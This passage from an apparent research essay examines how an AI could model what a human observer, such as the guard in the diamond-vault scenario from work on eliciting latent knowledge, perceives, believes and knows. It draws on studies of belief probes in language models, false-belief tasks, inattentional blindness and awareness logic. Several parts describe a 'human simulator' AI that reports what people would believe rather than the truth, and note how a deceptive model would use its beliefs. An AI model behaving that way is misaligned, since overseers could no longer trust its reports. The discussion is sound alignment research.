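| Something in the AI's computation reliably varies with it, and lowers the loss for that reason | An internal signal follows the swap and improves the forecast |
| In this very case, and because of that signal, the AI scores much better than it would have if its stated answer had been right | The duller sparkle matches the copy and would not match the diamond |

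The last two features in the table exclude the kind of luck found in Gettier's cases. A signal that matched the swap by chance would not qualify, because the match has to explain why the AI's forecasts are good. If the copy is perfect, the last feature is missing, because the forecast scores the same whichever stone is there. Christiano and colleagues don't treat any of the seven features as necessary, so the AI might still know about the swap. But someone would have to show this from its other forecasts, such as a correct prediction of the thief's arrival at the door.

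Elsewhere in their report, Christiano and colleagues say that an AI counts as understanding a question if it can predict people's answers to essentially any hypothetical question that would clarify the words. The requirement about language therefore means that in their clearest cases of an AI that knows better, the AI can already predict a great deal of what people would say, which is much of what human simulation requires.

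### Standards for belief in language models

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what would justify saying that a language model has beliefs. The schemes that pay people to reveal their beliefs don't work here, because a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can look inside the model. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises them over many steps, called layers, before it produces its next word. A *probe* is a small separate program that uses the numbers at some layer to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true.

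Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief. A model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough. In an earlier attempt, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

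**Coherence** means that the beliefs fit together. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, they don't need to know how many stars there are to know that the number can't be both even and odd. But sets of claims other than the model's beliefs can also be coherent, including what most Westerners believe.

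**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the numbers works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Without it, checking a probe on familiar questions gives researchers little reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that models seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences, even when both are about cities.

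**Use** means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the numbers that supposedly mark a sentence as true and checking whether the model's answers get worse. They can't test it fully because nobody has a good overall picture of how a language model turns beliefs into words. A deceptive model would also benefit from true beliefs, but would use them differently.

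Judging a probe by its accuracy runs into another form of the human-simulator problem. To check a probe, researchers need well-settled claims, and for these "true" usually coincides with "accepted by scientists" or "believed by most Westerners". A probe that had found the model's representation of human opinion could therefore score as well as one that had found the model's own view. Looking inside the AI doesn't remove the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues found with labelled answers, although tests of use provide evidence that answers alone can't.

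Meeting all four standards would show only that a model has beliefs, and that most of them are true on the questions researchers can check. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring the beliefs to be reasonable given the model's evidence, which is closer to the justification that philosophers look for in knowledge, and they admit this might be more appealing as philosophy. They chose accuracy because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do, and because accuracy is easier to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good material on the internet. So the standards don't distinguish a belief that is true by luck, like that of the guard with the recording, from knowledge.

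### Is there a definition that an AI could use?

None of these proposals gives the AI a complete procedure for deciding whether the guard knows something. Christiano and colleagues wrote their list for people judging an AI, and they say they don't know how to test for the listed features in an arbitrary situation. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards depend on reading and altering a model's internal states, which the AI can't do with the guard. But the AI could borrow the idea behind their accuracy standard, which they connect with the philosopher Donald Davidson. To understand a stranger's language, we begin by assuming that he is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The AI could likewise assume that the guard is right about whatever is plainly in front of him, and revise that assumption when it has reason to.

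Friedl and colleagues come closest to an account that a machine could calculate, but their account covers belief rather than knowledge. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world and assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model. An AI could apply this to the guard by combining a causal model of his beliefs with his observations to calculate which answer he would find most probable. The AI would get his beliefs wrong wherever he reasons badly.

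Adding a safety test to this would give a formula for knowledge. The guard knows p if p is true, he finds p most probable, and he would have been wrong in fewer than, say, 1 in 1,000 similar versions of the night. An AI with good enough models of the vault and the guard could calculate each part. But the designer would have to choose the threshold and define "similar", and the formula would still give the odd result for the guard who watches a recording of a very secure vault.

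People use the word "know" without a formula, and an AI could learn it from examples as they do. But if the labellers see only what the guard sees, they will say that he knows on the night of the recording, and the AI will learn their mistake. Trainers could instead write stories that mention everything relevant, including the recording, so that the labellers can judge each case correctly. The AI would still have to work out which story matches the real vault tonight. Its predictor would have to detect the recording, and it would need a model of the guard to work out what he has concluded from it.

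## Access to evidence and false belief

To predict what the guard believes, the AI must first work out what evidence has reached him. Suppose he watches the screen until midnight, sees the diamond on its pedestal and goes home. At two o'clock a thief takes the diamond and leaves a piece of glass so crude that anyone at the screen would notice the swap. The camera films it, but the guard is at home and still believes the diamond is in the vault.

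Christiano's two formulas use ω both for what the camera shows and for what the person observes, which works as long as the person sees the whole feed. Here the feed runs all night, but the guard sees it only until midnight. An AI that treated the whole feed as his evidence would wrongly conclude that he thinks the diamond is gone.

Evidence can also reach him without his seeing anything new. If a colleague rings at three to say that the stone looks odd, his belief may change, so the rule "he believes whatever he last saw" is not enough. He may also have missed evidence that was available to him, even if he sat in front of the glass for an hour.

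### The false-belief task

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children can keep track of what someone else has and hasn't seen. Wimmer and Perner introduced it in 1983. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, children aged three to nine watched two short scenes. In each, a character put an object in one place and left, and the object was moved to another place while he was away. The children had to show where he would look for it when he came back. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds chose the original place in both scenes, compared with 57 per cent of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86 per cent of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting explains few of the mistakes, since 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object started in only about 20 per cent of cases.

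Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, acted out a version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it started. In a second round, the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket.

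Every child answered the control questions correctly. Twenty-three of 27 preschool children with no diagnosis said in both rounds that Sally would look where she had left the marble, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of 20 autistic children failed both rounds, pointing each time to where the marble really was, and the other four passed. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group do not use a theory of mind.

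When asked where Sally believed the marble was, the children who failed said where it really was. A human simulator makes the opposite mistake by reporting the guard's belief when asked about the diamond itself.

The task works only because Sally is wrong. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child who considered Sally's belief and a child who just said where the marble was would both point to the basket. This is why Baron-Cohen and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think the strongest evidence that a child can think about mental states comes from cases where someone else's belief differs from the child's own. An AI's record on quiet nights and open thefts is similarly weak evidence that it models the guard's beliefs, because the guard is right on those nights.

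A child could also pass without thinking about Sally, by always naming the place where the marble started. Experimenters can catch this by letting Sally watch the move on some trials, which makes the new place the right answer. The shortcut is also harder to use in Wimmer and Perner's scenes, where the character went on to say that he wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Children who had correctly said where he would search also worked out, 85 per cent of the time, that he would send the friend to the original place and the rival to the other one. Because he was wrong about where the object was, his attempted lie would send the rival to it. To predict this, the children had to combine a false belief with a motive, as an AI must do to predict what a guard who hides his suspicion will say.

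### What someone sees, and what they take it to be

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. Level 1 is working out *what* someone can see, such as whether a wall blocks their view of a toy. Level 2 is working out *how* something looks to them. In a classic level 2 task, a child looks at a model of three mountains and chooses the picture that shows how the mountains look from another seat.

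Suppose the diamond is blue and the guard's screen is black and white. An AI with only level 1 would know that he can see the stone, and might expect him to notice if a thief replaced it with a yellow one. An AI with level 2 would work out that both stones look grey on his screen. Level 1 lets the AI identify which parts of a course of events, s, affect the guard's observations, while level 2 also lets it work out what he observes.

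Neither level requires attributing a belief. Baron-Cohen and colleagues point out that a child can solve such tasks with spatial skills alone, and cite work by Hobson in which autistic children did as well on them as their mental age would predict. An AI could likewise use the geometry of the room and the properties of the guard's screen to render his view perfectly, and still have no account of what he concluded from it.

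The guard may also know something under only one description. Suppose he sees a man he knows as the electrician walk into the vault, and the electrician is the thief. The AI, which knows both facts, may keep a single record for this man. If it notes only that the guard saw him go in, it may conclude that the guard believes a thief is in the vault and wrongly predict that the guard will call the police. The AI has to record that the guard believes the electrician is in the vault and doesn't know that the electrician is a thief.

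Butterfill and Apperly's *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* examines what someone would need to represent to track other people's perceptions and beliefs, at least within limits. It argues that she would not need to represent beliefs as such, and that infants, chimpanzees, scrub-jays and distracted adults may manage with less. One simple method would be to store which objects each person has encountered and where. This is enough to track Sally's false belief about where her marble is, but not the guard's mistake about the electrician, because it cannot represent two descriptions of the same man. People's quick glances seem to have a similar limit. When 3-year-olds, 4-year-olds and adults anticipate what someone is about to do, their eye movements do not reflect that person's false beliefs about an object's identity. People reason more flexibly when they answer in words.

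### Adults in the director task

Adults understand that other people can have false beliefs, but they don't always use what they know about someone else's view. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, describe a well-known experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr. A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a grid of 16 compartments holding everyday objects, with screens hiding some compartments from the director. The director told the participant which objects to move. She might say "move the tape", meaning a cassette they could both see, when the participant could also see a roll of sticky tape in a compartment hidden from her. She could not have meant the roll, because she didn't know it was there.

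Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30 per cent of such cases, and 71 per cent of them tried at least once in four cases. Nobody tried when the hidden object didn't fit the instruction.

Hawkins and Goodman think these errors come partly from good reasoning about the speaker. A director who knows that some objects are hidden from her would normally choose her words with care, but the experimenters had scripted her instructions, often with words that described the hidden object better than the visible one. A participant who expected her to be precise would therefore pick the object that best fitted her words.

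To test this, they ran two versions online with typed messages. With the scripted instructions, participants tried to move the hidden object in 43 per cent of cases. When directors wrote their own instructions, they were more precise, and the figure fell to 24 per cent. Excluding the two hardest sets of objects, a pair of hairbrushes and a pair of erasers, lowered it to 10 per cent. Even the directors' own descriptions of these objects were often ambiguous. Scripting therefore accounts for much of the effect, but participants still made some errors without it.

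The online participants had all passed a quiz checking that they understood what the director could not see. But knowing what someone has access to doesn't guarantee using that knowledge in every prediction. An AI might correctly say that the guard went home at midnight, then predict his answers as though he had stayed.

### The curse of knowledge

The director's hidden objects are a case of a wider problem, in which people who know more than someone else have to predict what that person thinks. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested the common assumption in economics that such predictions are accurate, and found that better-informed people tend to credit the other person with some of their own information.

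Let X be the thing to forecast, which is 1 if a theft has happened and 0 if it hasn't. The guard has information I₀. The AI has I₁, which includes everything in I₀ and more. E(X | I₀) is the best forecast of X from the guard's information. The AI's best forecast of the guard's forecast should then be

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

This is the law of iterated expectations. Someone who has all the guard's information can redo his calculation by ignoring whatever else they know. The law assumes that both start from the same probabilities. The AI and the guard don't, so the AI must also use the guard's estimates of how often thieves come instead of its own.

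Camerer and colleagues model the bias as a weighted average:

forecast of the other's forecast = w × E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) × E(X | I₀)

If w is 0, the forecaster ignores the extra information completely. If w is 1, he assumes that everyone else has it too.

Suppose the AI puts the chance of a theft at 0.98 and the guard puts it at 0.005. If the AI gives its own figure a weight w of 0.1, it would estimate the guard's figure as 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.005, or about 0.10, which is about 20 times the guard's actual figure. Once w passes about 0.51, the AI would expect him to think a theft was more likely than not. An owner who relied on these estimates would underestimate how badly the guard had been fooled.

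In the experiment, 51 business students read January 1980 reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings for that year. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing the first group's average prediction to within 10 per cent. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. Students who did the same task without seeing the actual earnings showed no such bias, so the extra information caused it. Telling students the correct average after each guess did not reduce the bias. It was about half as large among students who had traded in a small market for assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. The less biased traders traded slightly more, which may have given the others a better idea of the right price.

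People can't ignore a number they know, even when they are paid to. Camerer and colleagues suggest how this could happen with one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, whose earnings per share rose from $3.37 in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and should matter less the next year. This sentence stands out to a reader who has seen the $3.66 because it explains the rise, and he assumes that earlier readers gave it the same weight. Similarly, an AI that knows about the theft might give a lot of weight to a van that the guard saw parked outside at 11 o'clock, and infer that he must have been suspicious. The AI would be right about what the guard saw but would have interpreted it using knowledge he lacked.

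A second reason is that one's own view is usually a good guess at someone else's. If the guard is right on 99 nights in 100, an AI that is always right can attribute its own conclusion to him and be correct about his belief on those 99 nights. A learner that has seen only a few nights when the guard was wrong gains little from a more elaborate method.

In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom tested for this bias with a false-belief task hard enough for adults. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container first. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave red 34 per cent on average, compared with 23 per cent among those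 who knew only that it had moved. Knowing that it was in a purple container elsewhere in the room did not have this effect.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, later found a much smaller effect across seven experiments with 3,074 participants in total. They measured an effect of 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), compared with 0.47 in the original study. They calculate that a study of the original size would detect an effect this small only about 17 per cent of the time. In two of their experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red container a higher chance than uninformed people did. Their knowledge gave them no reason to favour red, so something other than the curse may be affecting the answers.

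*Replication of study ‘The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs’* (Abutto, 2023), which was self-published and had 374 participants, found 24.0 per cent against 20.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also describes two earlier replication attempts that found no significant effect. The results mostly lean in the same direction as Birch and Bloom's, so this task probably produces a small bias that their study overestimated.

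This does not refute Camerer and colleagues, who asked a different question. Participants in the violin experiment knew that Vicki was out of the room and only had to remember it. The business students had to imagine what other people would conclude from evidence they had all read. The curse of knowledge may be stronger when people must work out what others would conclude than when they must keep track of what others have seen, though neither experiment tests this directly.

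Birch and Bloom had also studied 3- to 5-year-olds, in *Children Are Cursed*. The younger children showed more of the bias, and they misjudged what another person knew only when they knew more than that person. If they had been confused about what other people know, they should also have made mistakes when they knew less. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) suggest that false-belief tests may partly measure how well a child overcomes the curse of knowledge. If so, a child who points to Anne's box might understand belief but be unable to set aside what she knows about the marble.

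### Bayesian theory of mind

To avoid the curse, an AI needs a way to calculate the guard's belief from his evidence alone, and Bayesian theory of mind provides one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a version that infers a person's beliefs and desires together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, describe one that also infers what the person has perceived.

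In this model, a person starts with some probabilities, sees part of what is happening, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and does whatever seems likely to get him what he wants. An observer who knows how this works can run the model backwards, and infer from someone's actions what he probably saw, believes and wants.

The forward direction is enough if the AI knows that the guard left at midnight. Suppose the guard initially believes there is a 1 in 100 chance of a theft tonight, with the theft equally likely to happen before or after midnight, and assumes that any theft would show on the screen.

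| Course of events | Screen until midnight | Guard's probability beforehand | Guard's probability after his shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Theft before midnight | Glass | 0.005 | 0 |
| Theft after midnight | Diamond | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The guard saw the diamond until he left, which rules out the second row. The other two probabilities add up to 0.995, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. So the next morning he puts the chance that the diamond is there at 0.990 / 0.995, or about 0.995. The AI is almost certain that the theft happened at two o'clock, but it leaves this out of the calculation because it must work from what the guard would have observed, which is the same in the first and third rows.

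Now suppose the AI doesn't know when the guard left. It thinks there is a 50% chance that he had gone by two and a 50% chance that he saw the swap. It also thinks that 9 guards in 10 would want to protect the diamond, and would raise the alarm 98% of the time if they saw a theft. The tenth would keep quiet to stay out of trouble. The AI observes that nobody raised the alarm.

| What the guard saw and wants | Probability beforehand | Chance of no alarm | Product | Probability afterwards |
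|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left before the swap | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 89% |
| Saw it, wants to protect the diamond | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 2% |
| Saw it, wants to stay out of trouble | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.559, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The guard's silence makes it more likely that he saw nothing. It also makes it more likely that, if he did see the swap, he is the kind of guard who keeps quiet. The AI therefore changes its view of both his evidence and his motives after one observation.

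The table gives different probabilities for three of the reports an AI might make about the guard. There is an 89 per cent chance that he believes the diamond is there and an 11 per cent chance that he knows it has gone. There is a 98 per cent chance that he would tell his employer it is there if asked, because a guard who knew it had gone but wanted to stay out of trouble would say the same.

People seem to reason in a similar way, since Baker and colleagues' model predicts with high accuracy what people infer about someone's mental states from his actions. The model assumes that the person acts rationally on his beliefs, so an AI using it would also need to correct for the guard's errors.

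### Statements about what someone believes

In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), Ying and colleagues connect the model's probabilities to the sentences people use to talk about each other's minds, such as "he thinks it might be in the safe". They first infer which combinations of goals, beliefs and plans would explain what someone does. They then check a sentence about the person's beliefs against each combination, using epistemic logic, a branch of logic with exact rules for words such as "believes" and "knows". The sentence should sound more acceptable when the combinations in which it is true are more probable.

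For the guard, "he believes that the diamond is there" holds only in the first of the three rows in the last table, so it gets 89 per cent. "He knows that the diamond has gone" holds in the other two rows and gets 11 per cent. "He doesn't know whether it has gone" also gets 89 per cent, although he would be surprised to hear that he doesn't know.

Ying and colleagues asked people to watch a character solve a puzzle involving locked doors and keys, and to judge what the character wanted and believed. Their model matched these judgments better than the simpler alternatives they tried. A follow-up, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), extends the approach to a wider range of statements about what someone knows or believes.

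The rules of such a puzzle fix what the character can see at every step, whereas in the vault the AI would have to find out for itself when the guard left, which way he was facing and whether anyone phoned him. The comparison also measures agreement with onlookers, who may suffer from the curse of knowledge themselves, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce any mistakes they made about the character.

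## Attention and awareness

An AI could know exactly what evidence reached someone and still be wrong about what he concludes. Christiano and colleagues propose having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, the observer, who sees the video and the list of actions. In their example, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of if he looked for them. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds his plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that nothing happened.

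The observer has the evidence he needs, because the operator's actions are on the list. He also knows no less than the operator, since Christiano and colleagues assume here that everyone understands the world in the same way. He could follow the plan if the operator explained it, but number 9 didn't occur to him.

To predict the observer's answer, an AI therefore needs to know which weaknesses he will think of, as well as what he knows in general. If it used everything he knows about cameras to check the actions against all hundred weaknesses, as ARC's better-reasoning simulator would, it would find number 9 and wrongly predict that he reports tampering. If he thinks of three at random, the chance that number 9 is among them is 3 in 100, so an AI that always predicts a miss will be right 97 per cent of the time. But people don't think of weaknesses at random. If number 9 was in the news last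 week, the observer may well check it first. The AI would do better if it knew what he had read, what his training covered and how long he spent looking.

Knowing how someone thinks doesn't reveal which idea he started from. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a person writes a message and encrypts it, an identical person who sees only the encrypted text would need an exponentially long time to work out the message.

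### Looking without noticing

A guard may look straight at evidence and not notice it. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone misses a fully visible but unexpected object because they are paying attention to something else.

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. The viewers counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman walked through the players for five seconds, either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla costume. The experimenters then asked the viewers whether they had noticed anything unusual, then asked more specific questions. Of the 192 people whose answers they analysed, 46 per cent had missed the woman.

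For half of the viewers, the experimenters filmed the teams and the woman separately and overlaid the films, so that everyone looked transparent. Of these viewers, 58 per cent missed her, but so did 33 per cent of those who watched an ordinary film. More people missed her when they had to count bounced and thrown passes separately (55 per cent against 36). The gorilla costume was black, and 73 per cent of people following the white team missed it, compared with 42 per cent of those following the black team. What a guard notices may similarly depend on what he is doing, so if he is counting visitors in white coats, he may be more likely to miss a thief dressed in black.

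Simons and Chabris doubt that the viewers saw the woman and immediately forgot her. They cite an earlier experiment in which Becklen and Cervone stopped the video when she was halfway across the court, and only 7 per cent of viewers reported her.

Experts miss things too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules (small growths). In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't see it, though eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked directly at it. So an AI that tracked the guard's eyes could be sure he had looked at the fake diamond without knowing whether he had noticed anything wrong with it.

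*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes another study, in which the unexpected object was medically important, unlike a gorilla. Radiologists searched for lung nodules in a scan that also showed a large breast mass, and 33 of 50 failed to report the mass. The scan contained swollen lymph nodes as well, so some radiologists may have found those and stopped looking, which would be a different failure from inattentional blindness.

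It is hard to predict who will miss something. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples that found little connection between cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. The evidence on experience is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58 per cent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33 per cent of experienced officers. But Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They interpret this as evidence of the analysts' skill at filtering out irrelevant information. An AI might therefore learn how often guards miss a swap but be unable to tell whether a particular guard missed one.

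People who say they noticed nothing may also have taken in more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In one, a red line flashed up while people were judging which arm of a cross was longer, and 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the experimenters asked these people which side the line had been on, 63.6 per cent answered correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In another experiment, an unexpected shape crossed the screen for five seconds. As a group, the people who denied noticing it still identified its colour and shape slightly better than chance, but not its position.

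In that experiment, 29 per cent of people said no when a shape had appeared, but only 7 per cent said yes when none had. Nartker and colleagues conclude that people lean towards answering no. They suggest that some are unsure of what they saw, and that others may worry that saying yes would make them look inattentive to their task. A guard could have the same worry. The results describe groups, so they don't show whether any particular person who said no had seen something.

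### A logic of awareness

The standard logic of knowledge has a related problem. It says a person knows whatever is true in every situation he considers possible, so he must know every logical consequence of what he knows, which no real person does. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) proposes several logics that avoid this. In one of them, roughly, a person must be aware of a concept before he can have beliefs about it.

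Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, set out the definitions for knowledge, and the same structure works for belief. For any statement p:

- K p means that p is true in every situation the person considers possible. This is *implicit* belief.
- A p means that p is among the statements he is aware of.
- X p means that he *explicitly* believes p.

The rule connecting them is

X p = K p and A p

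Let p be "someone exploited weakness 9". The actions on the list, together with what the observer knows about software, rule out every possibility in which nobody did, so K p holds. But the observer hasn't thought of weakness 9, so A p fails, and therefore X p fails too. If a colleague mentions "number 9" in passing, A p becomes true, and the observer can then believe p explicitly without having seen any new footage.

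The rule explains why the observer doesn't mention weakness 9, but not why he answers that nothing happened. Let t be "someone tampered with the camera". Exploiting weakness 9 is a way of tampering, so K t also holds. The observer has been looking for tampering, so he is aware of t. The rule therefore implies that he explicitly believes someone tampered with the camera, when he believes the opposite.

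Fagin and Halpern's approach allows other interpretations of awareness, such as the ability to work out whether a statement is true within a given time. On that interpretation, the observer isn't aware of t because he can't work it out before his shift ends, so he doesn't explicitly believe it. But under the rule, he still can't explicitly believe that nobody tampered with the camera, because an explicit belief must also be an implicit one and his evidence implies the opposite. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, also objects to defining explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness, and proposes a different framework.

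To derive the observer's conclusion that "nothing happened", the AI must also represent his inference from "none of the weaknesses I thought of was exploited" to "none at all was exploited". Suppose he starts with a 1 per cent probability of tampering, spread evenly over the hundred weaknesses, and that checking a weakness always shows whether anyone has exploited it. He checks three and finds that none was exploited. If he knows that there are 97 others, his probability should fall only to about 0.97 per cent (0.0097 / 0.9997), but if he thinks that his three are the only ones, it falls to zero.

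The observer might also be unsure whether his list is complete. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) extends the logic to cover this case. The earlier version could describe someone who knows that there are facts he is unaware of, but not someone who is unsure whether there are any. If the observer thinks it equally likely that there are three weaknesses or a hundred, his probability of tampering is about half a per cent. So the AI has to model both which possibilities the observer has in mind and how complete he thinks they are.

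### "Did you see any tampering?"

Suppose a thief's camera trick makes the picture flicker for two seconds at ten past one. Three guards are watching identical screens. One is absorbed in checking names against a visitor list and doesn't notice the flicker. Another notices it but never thinks of tampering. The third notices it, wonders about tampering, and decides that a cable is loose. In the morning their employer asks each guard whether he saw any tampering.

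| What happened | Belief about tampering before the question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| He didn't notice the flicker | None | "No, I saw nothing odd" |
| He noticed it but didn't consider tampering | None | "The picture did flicker. Could that have been it?" |
| He considered tampering and dismissed it | There was none | "No. The picture flickered, but that was a loose cable" |

During the night, only the guard who blamed the cable believed that nobody had tampered with the camera. Halpern and Rêgo discuss an axiom that captures the difference: a person is aware of p exactly when he is aware of "not p", so he can't dismiss a possibility without having it in mind. An AI that recorded each guard's view of tampering as "yes", "no" or a probability would have no way to represent a guard who had never thought about it. Some of the models that Halpern and Rêgo compare handle this by giving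 each situation its own vocabulary. A statement that uses concepts outside that vocabulary is neither true nor false in that situation.

If the employer accepts only a yes or a no, the guard who missed the flicker and the guard who blamed the cable give the same answer. But if an engineer then reports that all the cables are sound, the guard who blamed one has reason to change his mind, while the guard who missed the flicker learns nothing about the camera trick.

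These differences also affect how often anyone raises the alarm. Suppose a guard has a 1 in 2 chance of noticing the flicker, then a 1 in 5 chance of thinking of tampering, then a 1 in 2 chance of taking the idea seriously. He will raise the alarm 1 time in 20. An AI that modelled only what was on his screen, and assumed he would notice and understand it, would predict that he raises the alarm every time.

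### How a question changes the answer

The guard who noticed the flicker but hadn't thought of tampering changed his view because of the question. Asking "was the camera hacked?" makes a person aware that hacking is possible, and he may then reinterpret what he saw. The question can also be evidence, since he may assume his employer has a reason for asking.

Christiano's formula for the human simulator leaves this out, because the question, q, comes in only at the end, when the person turns his probabilities into a reply. To allow for awareness, the probabilities have to depend on the question too:

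HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P_q(s | O(s) = ω))

Here P_q replaces the original P and covers only the courses of events that the person has in mind after hearing q. If the observer at the vault is asked "Did anything happen?", he might think only of his three weaknesses. "Was the camera hacked?" might make him think of a few more. "Did anyone exploit weakness 9?" would make him think of the right one immediately, and his answer would change from no to yes.

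A question may help someone less if they never noticed the evidence. Simons and Chabris asked viewers a series of questions, ending with whether a gorilla, or a woman with an umbrella, had walked across the screen. Of the viewers who reported nothing in answer to the first question, only one reported the event in answer to a later one.

In a study that Hults and colleagues review, people reported noticing more when asked specific questions. Thirty-two surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. Only 4 said they had noticed anything unusual, but when the researchers asked about the screw and the nerve specifically, 13 said they had noticed at least one of them. Some may have seen the screw without thinking it unusual. The questions may also have led others to say they had noticed something they hadn't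 seen.

A question also changes what people look for afterwards. Hults and colleagues explain that researchers can usually test each person for inattentional blindness only once, because someone who has heard that unexpected objects may appear starts watching for them. A guard whose employer asks about hacking on Monday will watch the screen differently on Tuesday, so an AI that relied on his record from the week before might underestimate what he would notice.

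When an AI is trained on human answers, every label shows what a person thought after hearing a question. If the owner asks the AI whether the guard had suspected anything during the night, the owner wants to know what the guard thought beforehand, and the labels contain no direct examples of that. Asking the guard "do you know whether anyone hacked the camera?" would not help, because the question would make him aware of hacking even if he had not thought of it before. The AI would have to infer his earlier state of mind from what he did, such as whether he got up to check the camera.

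### Modelling someone else's attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory proposes that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, which it uses to control attention and which leads people to say they are aware of things. People use a similar model to understand what others are attending to. An AI with such a model of the guard's attention could represent him as busy with the visitor list even while his eyes were on the screen.

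The evidence in this section supports the theory only weakly. Nartker and colleagues say that researchers have used inattentional blindness to support theories of consciousness, including this one, by arguing that people are not aware of what they don't attend to. Their results cast doubt on that argument, because people who denied noticing an object could still report some of its features. None of these experiments tested whether people, or machines, predict others better by modelling their attention.

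Tests in artificial agents could address that, but only if they separated what someone pays attention to from what they can see. If an agent got better at directing its own attention once it had a model of that attention, this would show that the model is useful for control. It would not show that the agent could predict someone else's mistakes, or that an AI trained to match people's answers would develop such a model unprompted. A more relevant test would have the agent predict the answers of two guards who both look directly at the swap, one of whom is busy counting visitors. An agent that tracked only their eyes would make the same prediction for both, even though the guard who was counting might have missed the swap.

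## The limits of a person's inference

At eight in the evening, the guard reads in the insurance file that the diamond weighs 60 grams. Every hour, he also logs the weight of the stone on the pedestal, as shown by a scale underneath. The reading is always 52 grams, because the thief replaced the diamond with a copy at seven, before the guard's shift began. The guard remembers both numbers and knows that thieves sometimes leave copies. The difference in weight proves that the stone on the pedestal isn't the diamond, but he hasn't compared the numbers and still believes the diamond is there.

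An AI could know what a person saw, what they noticed and which possibilities they had in mind, and still wrongly predict that they suspect a theft. It also has to know which conclusions they draw.

### Logical omniscience

The standard logic of knowledge, in which a person knows whatever is true in every situation he considers possible, has no room for this guard. It goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* sets out an axiom that all such models obey, which makes knowledge "closed" under implication:

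K(φ → ψ) → (K φ → K ψ)

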